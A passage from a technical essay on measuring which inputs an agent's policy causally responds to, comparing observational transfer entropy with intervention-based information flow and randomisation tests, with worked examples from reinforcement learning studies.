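The causal measure in that comparison comes from Ay and Polani (2006), in *Information Flows in Causal Networks*. They keep the form of conditional mutual information but replace observed probabilities with the probabilities that would result from setting variables from outside. For an input X and other inputs O, the information flow to the action is

F(X→A | Ô) = Σ p(o) p(x|ô) p(a|x̂, ô) log₂ [ p(a|x̂, ô) / Σ p(x′|ô) p(a|x̂′, ô) ],

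where a hat marks a value that an experimenter has imposed, and the sum inside the brackets runs over the values x′ of the input. The fraction compares the action's probability when the input has a particular value with its average probability over all the values the input could take. The flow is zero if imposing different values makes no difference.

One of Ay and Polani's examples has the structure of two duplicate inputs. A coin toss sets both X and Y, and the action copies X. In the recorded data, X adds no information about the action once Y is known, so the conditional mutual information is zero. Imposing a value on Y breaks its link with the toss, but X still varies and the action still follows it, so the information flow from X is 1 bit. If a value is imposed on X instead, the action no longer varies with Y, so the flow from Y is zero. The measure therefore identifies the input that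 the agent reads.

Another example amounts to an agent that sounds an alarm only when two readings of the same coin toss disagree. The readings always agree, so the alarm never sounds and every observational measure is zero. If an experimenter fixes one reading, the toss determines whether the alarm sounds, and the information flow from the toss to the alarm is 1 bit.

The measure also distinguishes the two agents beside the blinking lamp, whose records are identical. If the experimenter imposes the agent's previous action, the lamp is still equally likely to be on or off. The flow from the lamp is 1 bit for the agent whose next action follows the lamp, and zero for the agent whose next action follows the imposed action.

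However, it does not solve the problem of the stop sensor. The factor p(x|ô) weights each value of the input by how often it would naturally occur once the other inputs are imposed, so a sensor that fires once in 1,000 steps still gets at most 0.011 bits. To measure how strongly the policy responds to a rare input, the experimenter has to make that input occur more often.

### Randomising one input at a time

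For a software agent, the test takes four steps:

1. Switch learning off and save a set of situations from recorded trajectories, each with the agent's full inputs and any internal memory.
2. In each situation, replace the input under test with several values chosen independently of everything else, and leave the other inputs and the memory as they were.
3. Record the action probabilities for each value. If the policy does not output them, rerun the agent many times from the same situation and count its actions.
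4. Calculate how much information the randomised value gives about the action in each situation, then average over situations.

If q(x) is the probability with which the experimenter chooses value x, and π(a|x, o) is the policy's probability of action a in situation o, the score for one situation is

Σ q(x) π(a|x, o) log₂ [ π(a|x, o) / π̄(a|o) ],

where π̄(a|o) is the average of π(a|x, o) over the chosen values. LuValle, Uthamacumaran and Zenil (2026), in *Causal Information Exchange as a Necessary Condition for Adaptive Regulation*, use this quantity for a single on-off variable that they leave alone or flip with equal probability. They show that it equals the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two resulting distributions. For a deterministic agent with two actions, it is 1 bit if flipping the input changes the action and zero if not. The average is then easy to explain, as the share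 of situations in which that input would have changed the decision.

With each on-off input set to 0 or 1 equally often, and assuming that the stop sensor is the only thing that halts its agent, the test gives these results:

| Input | Transfer entropy from the record | The same, other inputs known | Randomisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unseen lamp, signal recorded | 0.416 bits | 0 | 0 |
| Duplicate that the agent reads | 1 bit | 0 | 1 bit |
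| Duplicate that the agent ignores | 1 bit | 0 | 0 |
| Blinking lamp, copied without error | 0 | 0 | 1 bit |
| Stop sensor | 0.011 bits | 0.011 bits | 1 bit |

Neither column of observational scores distinguishes the two duplicates, but randomisation does.

Randomisation also removes some of the environment's effect on the score. The copying agent scores 0.531 bits whether its signal is normally a fresh toss each step, persists for a hundred steps or is almost always 1, because the experimenter now decides how the signal varies. The test situations can still affect the score if the agent's response to one input depends on another.

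*Partial Effective Information Decomposition for Synergistic Causality* argues for choosing every value equally often because the result then depends only on the mechanism, not on how common each value is. This choice is right for testing whether the policy responds to the stop sensor, but it would be misleading as an account of the recorded behaviour, which the sensor hardly affected. Reporting one score with equal probabilities and another with natural frequencies distinguishes the policy's response to the sensor from the sensor's effect on the recorded behaviour. For a continuous input, the experimenter also has to choose a range, and a wider range can produce a higher score.

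The experimenter should change the value that reaches the agent, which is not always the same as changing the world. *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) distinguishes an object's real features from the values given to an algorithm. Those values cause the algorithm's output, whatever the causal relations among the real features. Moving a real wall might change a robot's camera image, distance reading and route all at once, so a change in its actions would not show which input it used.

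### Agents that look the same until someone intervenes

Déletang, Grau-Moya and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Analysis of Agent Behavior for AI Safety*, ran such tests on trained reinforcement learning agents in small simulated worlds. In one, an agent walked down a corridor and turned left or right to collect a reward pill. The floor was grass or sand, and in the ordinary version the floor type always matched the pill's side. They trained agent A only on the two matching combinations of floor type and pill side, and agent B on all four.

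Both agents collected the pill at least 98.7% of the time in the ordinary version, where observation could not tell which cue they followed. The experimenters then changed the pill's side at random without changing the floor, and the floor without changing the pill. They report the probability of each turn over 1,000 runs. In bits, with both values of each cue equally common, the results are:

| Cue | Agent A, observed | Agent A, randomised | Agent B, observed | Agent B, randomised |
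|---|---|---|---|---|
| Side of the pill | 0.93 | 0.00 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Type of floor | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.96 | 0.00 |

Agent A had learned to follow the floor and almost ignored the pill. In the ordinary version, the leave-one-out scores would be zero for both cues and both agents, so an analyst with only the record could not have found this out.

A different experiment tested how an earlier observation affects a later action. Two agents, one with internal memory and one without, each saw a patch of grass or sand at the start of a corridor that indicated which way to turn at the end. Both turned correctly at least 97% of the time. The agent without memory walked along one wall or the other depending on the patch, so its position preserved the information.

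When the experimenters pushed the agents to the opposite wall, the one with memory still turned correctly 99.6% of the time. The other turned correctly in 10.7% of runs after one cue and 0.4% after the other. The cue affected the final turn of both agents, through memory in the first and through position in the second, and the experimenters could tell these apart only by pushing the agents. The randomisation test has to save and restore the agent's memory for the same reason. If the experimenter changes an early observation and then lets the episode continue, the measured effect includes all the later consequences of that change, such as the agent's new position.

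Intervention can also help show which agent influences the other within a time step. In another test, a red agent and a blue agent moved left or right simultaneously. The leader chose at random, and the other tried to match it. From observation alone, each agent was equally likely to be the leader. After the experimenters forced the red agent to go left and the blue one went right, the probability that blue was the leader rose to 82%.

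### What the test costs

To separate the effects of two sensors that always agree, the experimenter has to make them disagree. The agent's response may then be meaningless, as with the non-existent road signs in the Shapley example. *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem in predictive models. Shuffling one column of a dataset can create records of retired children, or of people who left school before they were born, and the model has to extrapolate to produce an output for them. *Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation* (2019) identifies a flexible learning method with correlated inputs as the dangerous combination, and a neural-network policy with overlapping sensors has both.

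Ay and Polani give a second version of the duplicate example, in which the agent copies its two inputs when they agree and picks at random when they disagree. In practice the inputs always agree, so the agent's record is identical to that of an agent that reads only the first input. The information flow from the first input is 1 bit for the agent that reads only that input, but 0.31 bits for this one. By symmetry, the flow from the second input is now also 0.31 bits. The flows differ only because the two agents would act differently if the inputs disagreed.

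One response is to allow only realistic changes to the input. Borgonovo and colleagues predict the input from the other inputs, shuffle only the prediction errors, and add them back to the predictions. They first convert every variable to a normal distribution, which keeps the altered values within the range of the data. They prove that, under a particular assumption about how the inputs depend on each other, the altered data have the same distribution as the original.

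But an exact duplicate has no unexplained part, so nothing remains to shuffle. *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects* (2025) makes a similar objection to shuffling within bins of correlated inputs. Shuffling this way largely avoids extrapolation but can greatly underestimate an input's importance, because it estimates the same quantity as dropping the input and refitting the model. Like the leave-one-out score, which rests on a similar idea, it misses the importance of duplicated inputs. The analyst must therefore choose between testing unrealistic inputs and losing the ability to tell overlapping ones apart. Unrealistic inputs are worth the risk for finding out which sensor the agent reads, as long as the analyst reports how far the tested combinations lie from the recorded data. Restricted changes are safer for estimating what matters in normal operation.

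Changing one input at a time can also miss redundant inputs. If an agent follows the majority of three identical sensors, altering any one leaves the other two in agreement, so the action stays the same. Each sensor then scores zero, although together they determine every action. Randomising groups of inputs as well solves this, but the number of possible groups doubles with each added input.

The agent's own randomness can also hide a response. LuValle and colleagues consider a recipient whose state is the exclusive-or of the intervention and a fair coin toss. An agent built this way would take action 1 with probability one half whatever its sensor showed, so the score would be zero. Yet with the same coin toss, a different reading would have reversed the action every time. An experimenter who controls the simulator's random seed can detect this by comparing pairs of runs with the same seed.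 These comparisons show whether individual actions would have changed, whereas the score measures changes in the action probabilities, so the two results need to be reported separately.

If the policy does not output probabilities, the analyst has to count actions, which brings back the bias from counting. With two actions, two input values and 100 reruns per situation, an irrelevant input would appear to carry about 0.007 bits. Scores for successive actions can't simply be added. LuValle and colleagues point out that one random flip transmits at most 1 bit in total, however many later events it affects.

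The test's greatest limitation is that the analyst needs a copy of the agent that can be returned to the same state repeatedly, which rules out animals and many commercial systems. A partial intervention is sometimes possible. For example, Lungarella and Sporns replayed recorded motor commands to stop a robot's head from responding to its camera. With an animal, the analyst can randomise an external stimulus, though this can affect several of the animal's senses at once.

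### The same test from actions to states

Seitzer, Schölkopf and Martius (2021) apply the same idea in the other direction in *Causal Influence Detection for Improving Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning*, to find out when an agent's actions affect its surroundings. In one example, a robot arm can move an object on a table only when the object is within reach. In each state, they choose actions uniformly at random and measure how much information the action gives about the object's next position. They estimate this with a neural network that predicts where the object will be after each possible action.

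In a simulated task where an arm picks up an object and places it elsewhere, the measure detected states where the agent had influence, with an average precision of 0.96. A score based on entropy alone reached 0.73, and a record of physical contacts reached 0.77. Rewarding the agent for visiting those states helped it learn from less experience.

Seitzer and colleagues also prove that how the random actions are chosen does not affect whether the measure is zero, as long as every action has some chance of occurring. The same reasoning applies to inputs. Randomising the stop sensor half the time or once in 1,000 steps gives very different numbers of bits, but both are above zero if the agent responds.

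Yu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Goal Discovery with Causal Capacity for Efficient Reinforcement Learning*, derive an upper limit on transfer entropy when the action is set by intervention. They call this limit causal capacity, and it equals the entropy of the next state when the agent acts at random. It is higher at a crossroads than on a one-way road, and they use the states where it is highest as intermediate goals for exploration. Causal capacity is easier to estimate than the effect of each action, but it also includes randomness that the agent does not control. If wind blew an agent around at random whatever it did, causal capacity would be high even though the agent's influence, by Seitzer and colleagues' measure, would be zero.
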